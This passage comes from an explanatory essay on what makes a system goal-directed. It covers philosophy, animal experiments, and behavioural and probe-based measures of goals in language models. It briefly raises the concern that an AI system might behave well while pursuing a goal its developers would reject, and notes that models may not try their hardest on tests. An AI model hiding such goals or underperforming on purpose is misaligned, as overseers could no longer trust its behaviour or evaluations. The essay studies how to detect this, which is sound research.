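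But suppose the program's booking fees pay for the computer it runs on, and then a donor takes over the bill. Its bookings no longer help keep it running, so a theory based on self-maintenance might imply that it has lost an end of its own. Yet it looks for flights exactly as before. To predict which website it will try next, we need to know that it is trying to get someone to Rome, but not who pays for the computer.

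Self-maintenance therefore seems relevant to a different question, whether a system has interests. It may explain why a successful hunt is good for a falcon but sinking a ship isn't good for a torpedo. It doesn't explain what the falcon and the torpedo have in common while they are chasing something, or how to tell what each one's goal is.

### Ends that harm the system

Animals also pursue things that destroy them. Pacific salmon swim up rivers, breed and die. If a salmon's goal is its own continued existence, the journey looks like a mistake, though hardly any biologist would call it one. A defender of closure could treat parents and offspring as a single organisation that extends over time. The journey would then help to maintain that organisation rather than the individual salmon.

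Human habits raise the same difficulty, but Barandiaran and Rama have a better answer here. On their account, a person's web of habits maintains itself, as the body does. Smoking can be part of that web, and so serve one of the person's goals, even though it damages their lungs. But a smoker may want to quit, move abroad and live in an entirely different way, and this goal would break up much of the present web. One could reply that the goal preserves the person's identity at some deeper level, but if any goal can count as preserving an identity, the claim that goals depend on self-maintenance no longer rules anything out.

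Field theory allows harmful ends, as when a moth follows a light into a flame. The autogen can't have harmful ends, because its only end is its own persistence. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that human purposes evolved from simple ends like this, but leave it to future research to explain how.

### Does the autogen represent its end?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also make a bolder claim, that the hologenic constraint *represents* the end it helps to bring about. They start from human purposes. Someone driving across town has only a rough idea of the destination, and that idea limits the choice of routes without fixing every turn. The hologenic constraint, they argue, likewise limits which chemical changes can follow a break, without fixing which molecules take part. They use "represent" as molecular biologists do when they say that a stretch of DNA represents a protein's amino acid sequence,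 and don't mean that the autogen has a mind.

They give three reasons. The autogen's target is its own persistence, so things can go well or badly for it. It has a kind of memory, because its organisation survives when its molecules are replaced. And it discriminates between two conditions, because it is inert when whole and active when broken.

None of these seems to require representation. A flame also persists while its material changes, and if things can go badly for an autogen, they can go badly for a candle flame when the wax runs out. A mousetrap also behaves differently when something touches it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon consider the objection that crystals pass on their pattern too, and reply that a crystal does no work to counter damage. That may separate crystals from autogens, but a thing can repair itself without representing what it is repairing.

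The comparison with DNA also weakens García-Valdecasas and Deacon's argument. A gene is separate from the protein it codes for, so the two can fail to match. A cell can carry the gene without making the protein, and a copying error can leave it with a gene for the wrong protein. In the autogen, García-Valdecasas and Deacon say, no particular molecule carries the information. The hologenic constraint is the dependence between the two processes, and the end is for that same dependence to continue. Repair can fail, but the constraint can't stand for the wrong end, because it isn't separate from the end it is supposed to stand for. If a slightly different catalyst got in and the autogen rebuilt itself around it, the autogen would maintain the new pattern from then on.

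The word "maintains" would therefore describe the autogen just as well as "represents". A young zebra finch's memory of its father's song is a better candidate for a representation, because the finch can have the memory while it is still singing something else.

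## Must a goal be represented inside the system?

A young zebra finch remembers its father's song before it can sing it, so something inside the bird represents an outcome it hasn't yet reached. If every goal-directed system contained such a state, unreached goals would be less puzzling, since a representation can exist without the thing it represents. A cat at an empty mousehole would be after a mouse rather than a bird because something in its brain represented a mouse. But a definition of goal-directedness that required such a state would no longer be behavioural, because two cats could behave in exactly the same way and have different goals.

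### Mayr's program

Mayr's program, which contains the goal in coded form, was an early version of this idea. As Okasha explains, Mayr was mainly thinking of instructions in DNA. A program is "closed" if the genes fix it completely and "open" if learning can add to it, and Mayr held that open programs control most complex animal behaviour. In his view, a process is goal-directed because a program starts it, and negative feedback only makes the process more accurate.

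Nagel replied that this counts too many things as goal-directed. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the leg kicks. The body's inherited program controls the kick, but Nagel thought the kick obviously had no goal. Mayr could perhaps reply that it does have one, since the same reflex helps to stop a standing person's knee from buckling, and that the doctor's tap triggers it by mistake, much as a fatty deposit triggers clotting.

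Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe the program. Okasha replies that how we detect a goal is a separate question from what having one consists in. This reply would protect any theory that appeals to a hidden state, but anyone who holds such a theory still needs a way to find out what that state is. Otherwise they will go on judging goals from behaviour and will never be able to use the theory to correct those judgements.

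Okasha, who considers the program at best a metaphor, rejects it for a different reason. Conditions outside a cell often influence which genes are active in it, so it is misleading to describe the genome as a fixed set of instructions that starts and directs everything an organism does.

### Why prefer representations?

Okasha suggests keeping Mayr's idea that something inside the system determines its goal, but replacing the program with a representation. Cognitive scientists already use representations, including unconscious ones, to explain how animals and their parts work, and philosophers have made progress in saying what representations are.

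Representations also make it easier to explain why human action counts as goal-directed. Someone who takes up the piano, practises for a week and then switches to chess isn't very persistent, but did have the goal of learning the piano. Okasha argues that we count such behaviour as goal-directed because it comes from a conscious representation of a goal, not because it resembles the way a body regulates its temperature. Mayr put deliberate action in a separate category from behaviour that runs on a program, so he can't easily say what the two have in common.

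The tadpole is harder to include because, if a goal must be represented, something in the tadpole, presumably its genes, has to represent the adult frog. Woodfield had proposed extending the idea of a goal from people to anything with an inner state suitably like wanting. Nagel answered that a tadpole's genetic material is not usefully like a desire or a belief. Okasha leaves open whether genes can represent an outcome in some weaker sense. If they can't, he thinks we may have to accept that a tadpole's growth and a person's plans share no real property that makes both goal-directed.

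### Does a thermostat's dial represent anything?

The philosopher Fred Adams applied the idea to machines in 1979. As Tugby describes it, Adams held that a feedback system gets its signals from a representation of the target rather than from the target itself. A thermostat responds to the difference between the room's temperature and the setting of its dial. Its goal can therefore be 20 °C even if the heater is too weak to get the room that warm.

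Tugby points out that Adams must mean this literally. The goal is supposed to belong to the thermostat itself, so it isn't enough that people can read the dial. If someone scratched off the numbers, the thermostat would work as before, because it depends on a mechanical setting, such as the distance between the metal strip and an electrical contact.

It is hard to say what makes this setting stand for 20 °C. The temperature the room reaches can't be what does so, because then a weak heater that only got the room to 15 °C would change the goal to 15 °C. If the maker's calibration does so, the goal depends on something outside the device. The best answer may be that the setting stands for the temperature at which the strip *would* switch the heater off. That is 20 °C even if the heater is weak, and 26 °C if the strip is bent. But this only describes how the thermostat would behave, so calling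 the setting a representation adds little.

Tugby also suspects that the theory is circular. A state seems to need intentionality, the property of being about something, as thoughts are, in order to represent something that doesn't exist. Intentionality may itself involve being directed at an end, and many philosophers think that only minds have it. George Molnar argued that purely physical powers have it too, but he had to include those of electrons. If he was right, intentionality can't explain why a thermostat has a goal and a stone does not.

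The problem of multiple goals arises again for representations. A missile's guidance system may contain a signal that represents its target, but it is unclear whether the signal represents this ship, any ship or any source of heat. In many theories of meaning, the answer depends on what past selection favoured. An inner state might then determine the system's goal, but only in combination with the state's history.

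The Watt governor has no dial for setting a speed. The engine speed it maintains depends on things like the weight of its balls and the shape of its linkage. If a goal must be represented inside the system, then either the governor has no goal or the weight of a metal ball is part of a representation. It seems better to say that some systems pursue goals without representing them, and to ask which ones do represent them.

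### The rats that stopped pressing

Psychologists who study animals often use "goal-directed" more narrowly than Mayr or Nagel did. They would usually call an insect's flight towards a light an instinct. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, count an action as goal-directed only if the animal desires the outcome and believes that the action causes it. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may meet both conditions. But the food may instead have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat presses without anticipating food.

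Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate these explanations. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the design:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of pellet, either sugar or grain. They got the other type free, whatever they did.
2. The experimenters removed the lever and made the rats ill after eating one type of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For the experimental group this was the type they had earned, and for the control group it was the free type.
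3. The experimenters put the lever back but no longer delivered any pellets.

The experimental group pressed less than the control group. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson got the same result whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. They confirmed afterwards that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

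The last step had to be unrewarded because, if pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned that pressing now produced something nasty. This happened in *Stimulus control of habits*, where rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, but less once pellets arrived.

Pressing the lever had never made the rats in the 1981 study ill. They had learned separately that the lever produced a certain type of pellet and that this type was now disgusting, and to press less they had to combine the two. This is good evidence that something inside them represented the pellet even though none was in sight.

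The inner state need not affect every step of a pursuit equally. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Eight rats received an injection immediately after drinking it that made them ill. The other eight received the injection six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. In an unrewarded test the next day, the first group performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action about as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after their illness did cut back on the first action. So for a time, the drink's loss of value affected only the second step, and it is hard to say whether getting the drink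 was still the rats' goal.

Devaluing a reward doesn't always reduce rats' efforts to get it. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, illness cut rats' saccharin intake from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres but had no effect on how much they pressed the saccharin lever in an unrewarded test. Psychologists call such pressing a habit. Even in the successful 1981 experiments, rats still did some pressing after the devaluation. Dickinson later suggested that this remaining pressing was habitual, in a passage that appears in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*.

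Whether a rat responds to devaluation seems to depend a lot on its training. Suppose a rat gets one pellet for every ten presses on average. Pressing 20 times a minute instead of 10 doubles its pellets from one to two a minute. If a new pellet instead becomes available about once a minute, either rate earns about one a minute. Perez and Dickinson report that the first schedule more readily produces rats that respond to devaluation, even when experimenters match how often a press produces a pellet. They argue that rats learn what pressing achieves by experiencing how their rate of pressing affects how much food they get. Dickinson concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training.

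Two rats may therefore press at the same rate for different reasons. But the experimenters found this out through a behavioural test, by changing the value of the pellets and counting presses. Someone who defines goals by behaviour could say that the drop in pressing is part of having the pellet as a goal, and treat the representation as the mechanism that explains the drop.

### The spider that seemed to plan

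Devaluation experiments are convincing because they rule out a specific simpler explanation. Behaviour that merely looks intelligent is much weaker evidence. *Portia* spiders, for example, take detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Before setting off, they seem to scan the ground, as if choosing a route.

Okasha takes the example from Louise Barrett's 2011 work and says that experiments found no planning. At each moment, the spider chooses its direction according to whether it sees horizontal lines. In its usual surroundings, this rule leads it to the prey by the most direct route. Okasha concludes that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would be a mistake and make the behaviour harder to understand.

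The experiments count against an inner plan of the route, but not necessarily against a goal. The spider reaches its prey from different places and gets around obstacles, so its hunting is still plastic and persistent. We can't infer from the rule or the detour alone whether the spider retains any trace of the prey while it can't see it. One could test this by removing the prey and by making the spider ill after it eats that kind of prey.

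### How far ahead does the system look?

Instead of requiring a representation of the goal, one could grade systems by how far into the future their inner models reach. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed this on the basis of the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes organisms as if they had a statistical model of what causes their sensations and acted to keep a quantity called free energy low:

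free energy = −log *P*(*o*) + *D*.

*P*(*o*) is the probability that the model gives to an observation *o*, so the first term, the surprise, is large when the observation is improbable. If an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to a comfortable temperature and 0.1 to overheating, the surprise is about 0.15 bits for the comfortable temperature and 3.3 bits for overheating. *D* measures how far the animal's estimate of the hidden causes is from the best estimate its model allows, and is never negative. An overheated animal can lower *D* by working out that it is in the sun, and can lower its surprise by moving into the shade.

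All this concerns the present, but a system that plans must also compare the likely results of different actions. In the theory, each course of action has a score, its *expected* free energy, which is its expected penalty minus the information it is expected to provide. Suppose someone doesn't know how hot their tea is. Gulping it has an expected penalty of 3 because it may scald them, and sipping it has an expected penalty of 1. Either would tell them the temperature, which is worth 1, so gulping scores 2 and sipping scores 0. Lower scores are better, so sipping is the better choice.

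On this proposal, the cooling tea is directed towards room temperature only in the most basic sense, because its cooling depends only on how much warmer than the room it is now. Natural selection also lacks foresight, since it favours whatever does better now. A person who adds milk to avoid a scald has a model with *temporal depth*, meaning that it covers the consequences of actions not yet taken. Supporters of the proposal reserve the fuller kind of goal-directedness for systems with such models.

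Temporal depth helps separate planning from simple regulation, but it doesn't identify a system's goal. Two chess programs might both look ten moves ahead, one trying to win and the other trying to lose. The model might also exist only in a theorist's description of the system. A theorist can describe many systems as if they were minimising free energy, and the spider *Portia* hunts as if it had planned its route. Attributing a certain depth to a spider or a machine requires evidence that it actually uses a model that reaches that far.

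### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can search for such evidence more directly in an AI system, because they can record everything that happens inside it. The search also has a practical purpose, since a system might behave well while pursuing a goal its developers would reject. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a group of OpenAI agents and considered two possible motives for the same behaviour.

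Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, with a search for representations inside it. The model received a text version of a square grid, with its own position, the walls and a goal square marked, and had to reach the goal by moving one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to mazes.

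The model chose good moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. But when the experimenters removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

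Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its detours would then resemble the behaviour of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for a pellet it no longer wants. But the detours would also fit a second goal of collecting keys, or a mistaken belief that the key would be needed.

Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs designed to read specific information from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted the contents of each grid square from activity recorded just before the model began to reason about its move. It was right for about 70 per cent of squares. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but was worse at finding walls. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted signals had an accuracy of 39.1 per cent on 11 by 11 grids, compared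 with 75.7 per cent for the first probe. This suggests that the model stores the map in a complicated form.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9 per cent of them were right on that map. They conclude that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

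The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but not strong. Some moves that are wrong on the real grid will be right on any inaccurate map by chance, especially when the grid has few walls and two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The recovered map also fitted the model's behaviour slightly less well overall. About 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were right on that map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think the worse fit may be because they reduced a blurred estimate of each position to a single square.

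They also tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity. Their best probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned and 41.5 per cent before, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Activity from before the reasoning was more informative about the first five moves together, but the probe got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time, but it is a weak baseline because paths across a grid often continue in the same direction for several moves. The accuracy of recovering the map fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent after. The model may at first represent the whole grid roughly, and later represent mainly the next move.

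Detecting the goal square's position with a probe shows that the model has information about the goal, but not that it has that goal. The prompt states where the square is, so a model that only had to describe the grid might store its position too. To show that this information guides the model, one would have to change the stored position and see whether the model heads somewhere else.

Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at this by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing it in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid, which is close to showing it a different grid, or just before it gives its move, which is close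 to choosing the move for it. Neither replacement therefore isolates a representation of the goal.

A devaluation test could help to distinguish a model's representation of its goal from its map of the environment. Experimenters could mark two squares on a grid and tell the model to reach one of them, then tell it to reach the other without changing the grid. An internal state that changed with the instruction would contain more than a map of the grid. If altering that state alone also made the model go to the other square, the state would be a good candidate for a representation of the goal.

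## How is goal-directedness measured from the behaviour of AI systems?

Few outside researchers can alter the internal states of the leading AI models, and even those who can are still learning to interpret them. Most attempts to measure goal-directedness in AI systems therefore start from behaviour. Researchers usually describe the behaviour as a *policy*, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and a possible goal as a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes that serve the goal better. Every policy maximises some utility function, so this alone cannot distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't.

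### Everything maximises something

A robot arm that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each movement it makes and 0 to any other movement it could have made at that moment, because no other way of moving would score higher. Similarly, a stone maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still. Any behaviour at all maximises a function that gives every outcome the same number.

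This triviality problem became important in debates about AI because of an argument from *coherence*. Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, a penny to swap coffee for juice, and a penny to swap juice for tea. After three swaps they would have their tea back and be three pence poorer. Anyone whose preferences are consistent enough to avoid such losses, and meet certain other conditions, chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses the view that advanced AI will therefore tend to be goal-directed, and names Rohin Shah as an opponent of it. Shah argued that the twitching arm also maximises a utility function, so maximising one doesn't make a system goal-directed.

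Grace replies that coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directedness, but this is a claim about how systems develop. To tell whether a particular system has a goal, we still need a reason to reject utility functions like the one for the twitching arm.

That function is suspicious because it is at least as complicated as the list of movements it is supposed to explain, and because it is about the movements themselves rather than anything they bring about. One could therefore require goals to be simple, or to concern something other than the system's own actions.

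### The intentional stance

Several of the measures build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. In the *design stance*, we assume it will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set without knowing how it is built. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess computer can use this stance to predict that it will capture an undefended queen, even though they can't calculate the currents in its circuits.

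According to Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The system doesn't need to contain a representation of the goal. The twitching arm's utility function fails this test because we would have to know the arm's movements before we could write the function down. To turn the idea into a measure, we have to decide how to score goal-based predictions and which other method of prediction to compare them with.

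### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared the intentional stance with a mechanical one by considering two kinds of explanation for a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A *device* explanation is a direct rule for which outputs follow which inputs. An *agent* explanation is a goal, together with the prediction that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it.

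They illustrated the difference with three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is simpler to describe with physics than as wanting to reach the ground, because that goal alone doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, they considered the part of AlphaGo that can choose good moves in the board game go without searching ahead. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

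The probability that a system is an agent is then

*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability that the agent explanations, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same for the device explanations. The formula assumes that agents and devices were equally likely before anyone observed the system. Within each group, simpler explanations can count for more. In the most general version, an explanation that takes *L* bits to write down gets a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight.

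Suppose a robot's behaviour has a 12-bit agent explanation and a 20-bit device explanation, both of which predict it perfectly, and we can ignore all others. The agent explanation then has 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 times the weight of the device explanation, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 256/257, or 99.6 per cent. Now suppose that it takes 20 bits to list the twitching arm's movements. A utility function contrived to fit them is allowed, but it can't be shorter than the list, because it must contain the same list, plus perhaps 2 bits to make those movements the arm's goal. The agent explanation then has a quarter of the weight of the device explanation, and the probability that the arm is an agent is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent.

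The effect of this preference for simplicity depends on what a device explanation may contain. If it may contain a general planning procedure, one can describe any agent as a device that works out the best way to reach a certain goal and then does it. The device explanation is then longer than the agent explanation by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute, which adds a penalty for planning in device explanations. But agent explanations would still carry no penalty for planning, so almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for a goal's length. These adjustments are reasonable, but a slightly different one could change whether a thermostat counts as an agent.

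Orseau and colleagues tested the method by moving a triangle one square at a time through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They restricted the possible explanations so that a device could respond only to the kind of square in front of it and its last move, and an agent's goal had to be one of the four balloons.

| Path of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
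| Straight on, turning at each wall | Almost 0 |
| Directly to a balloon | 99.9% |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Almost 100% |
| At random for 100 steps | 8% |

The fourth path is encouraging because it shows that a system can be inefficient and still count as an agent. The second is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple rule for turning explains the triangle's path just as well as a desire to avoid walls. But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they allowed, so they never compared the two explanations. The random path shows another limitation. Neither kind of explanation predicted it better than blind guessing, yet the method still gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device, because there was no third option.

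In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps a single goal, the device explanation fitted better, but when they allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation fitted much better. Allowing such changes would help with the cat that gives up on the mouse when its owner offers salmon, since we could say that the cat had two goals in turn.

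### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids triviality the other way, by specifying what the goal is about. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell which end has the cheese. A causal model has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The cheese's location affects which way the mouse goes, and together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The supposed goal is a utility function that gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

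We then need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always go to the cheese, but a clumsy mouse might have the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average level of utility that the mouse could attain. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still attaining it, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, this policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever end it is at. Finally, they pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse really does. In full,

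MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*m*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log *m*(*D* | *o*<sub>*D*</sub>) − log (1/*n*<sub>*D*</sub>) ) ].

Here *π* is the system's actual policy, *U* is the utility function, and *m* is one of the maximally random policies just described. The sum is over the system's decisions *D*, where *o*<sub>*D*</sub> is the information the system responds to, *n*<sub>*D*</sub> is the number of options, and *m*(*D* | *o*<sub>*D*</sub>) is the probability under *m* of the option the system chose. E<sub>*π*</sub> is the average over what happens when the system follows *π*. If the logarithms are to base 2, the score is in bits.

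For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives probability 0.8 to the right end and 0.2 to the wrong one, while guessing gives 0.5 to each. The score is

0.8 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
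| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | −0.28 bits |
| Never | 1 bit | −1 bit |

A mouse that never goes to the cheese scores as high as one that always does, because the assumption that it does as badly as possible predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. A mouse that always goes the wrong way must be responding to where the cheese is, but it would be odd to call getting the cheese its goal. They suggest that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance, as in the last column of the table.

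A mouse that always turns right gets the cheese half the time and scores 0. Its behaviour is completely regular, but supposing that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict which way it will turn. The score is also 0 for a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, since it predicts only random behaviour, and for any goal whose achievement the system can't affect.

The twitching arm is harder to exclude, because the researcher has to restrict which variables a goal can be about. If the supposed goal is about which way the mouse turns, the mouse that always turns right scores a full bit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if one considers enough utility functions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes wouldn't be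 very informative.

MEG also compares the goal with a weaker alternative than Orseau and colleagues do. Suppose we treat a marble's movement in a bowl as a choice between left and right, and reaching the bottom as its goal. The marble always moves towards the bottom, so it scores a full bit. We can infer from this score that the marble's direction isn't random, but not whether a mechanical explanation would be better.

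### When nobody knows the goal

A researcher might suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' tastes, but not know in what way. The researcher can then calculate MEG for a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. For the mouse, only three functions over whether it gets the cheese need to be checked: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that values both outcomes equally. All others are equivalent to one of these, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the score. The mouse that always goes the wrong way then scores 1 bit without a special rule, since it behaves as if it wants to avoid cheese.

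For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function by a neural network and adjust the network to raise the score. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound. They tried this in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards 0, both for the true goal and for the best goal the search found.

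They then enlarged the goal from one square to several, which made it easier to reach. The score for the true goal fell, because doing well on an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. In the terms used for the greenhouse, a goal that allows more outcomes is worth fewer bits. But the highest score over all utility functions stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. Its behaviour was therefore a better fit for the narrower goal of reaching only those squares than for its actual goal.

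A theorem about MEG has a similar consequence for chains of effects. If a falcon's flying affects whether its chicks eat only by affecting whether it catches a pigeon, then the falcon's highest score for the catch is at least as great as its highest score for the chicks' meal. MEG can therefore never show that a more distant goal is the real one if the system affects it only through a nearer one. This is useful for AI safety, because researchers can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term outcome. But it doesn't help to decide whether the falcon's goal is the catch or the meal.

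MEG also adds up over decisions. In a series of separate corridors, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 5.6 bits after 20 choices, while a mouse that never makes a mistake scores only 5 bits after five. MacDermott and colleagues accept that larger problems give more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. The total is therefore a poor way to compare the mice unless they face the same problem.

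### Unable or not trying?

A mouse that often misses the cheese might get a low MEG score because it has little interest in the cheese or because it has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard describe several mazes in which they find MEG's results unintuitive. They think a measure that accounts for ability could in theory avoid some of these problems.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed such a measure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

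goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-capability score − random score).

The random score is what a model would get by choosing its actions at random, and the full-capability score is what it would get by fully using its abilities. Suppose these are 2 and 10, and the model scores 6. Its goal-directedness is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. A weaker model that also scores 6, but couldn't have done better, has a goal-directedness of 1. A negative result means the model did worse than chance, and a result above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

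To estimate the full-capability score, Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that they could divide into smaller ones. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the available blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so a single measurement of an 8-centimetre block would be off by about 0.8 centimetres, but the average of 16 measurements by only about 0.2. In a separate task, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of this builder's towers was the model's full-capability score.

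In the second task, the model knew the heights and had to say how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined the earlier tasks, so the model had to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on eight models: three Gemini models from Google, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with scores too near 1 (full use) for the researchers to be sure they fell short. All eight models are now old, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

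The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any. Everitt and colleagues tested whether the larger tasks' extra text caused the drop and found that it didn't explain it.

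The results also suggest that the measure differs from ordinary performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness on that task was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking was also similar in a further test, where a tower of blocks fell down partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the first task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse, but encouragement alone didn't bring it near its full capability.

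The measure depends on models trying their hardest on the small tasks. If a model scores 6 when its results on the small tasks predict 10, but it could have scored 14, its measured goal-directedness is 0.5 when it should be 0.33. A model that made half an effort at everything might get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks need less persistence than long ones, which is plausible and fits the drop in measurements. The drop shows that models try less hard on larger tasks, but they may still not try their hardest on small ones.

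A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks a goal. Everitt and colleagues measured how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping answers short. A model that took one measurement per block might have been pursuing brevity effectively. It might also have been satisficing, in Simon's sense, by stopping once its tower was good enough. So this measure is closer to a measure of diligence in a person. It helps us assess how well a system pursues a goal that somebody has already identified, whereas the falcon and the stone differ in whether they have a goal at all.

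The grid tests of GPT-OSS-20B show why a measure of goal-directedness should allow for a system's ability. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best possible moves, rather than with the best it could manage. All of its moves were optimal in completely open grids, but only 66.6 per cent were optimal in mazes. It would be strange to conclude from this that the model cared less about reaching the goal in a maze.

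Their comparison with the best moves can also miss a preference. In one experiment, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, but taking that route didn't count as a mistake because both routes were optimal. The proportion of optimal moves was slightly higher than in an identical grid without the key (76.0 per cent compared with 74.3), although the model reached the goal slightly less often. The experimenters could see that the key attracted the model only by looking at which route it took.

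### Policies that suit many goals

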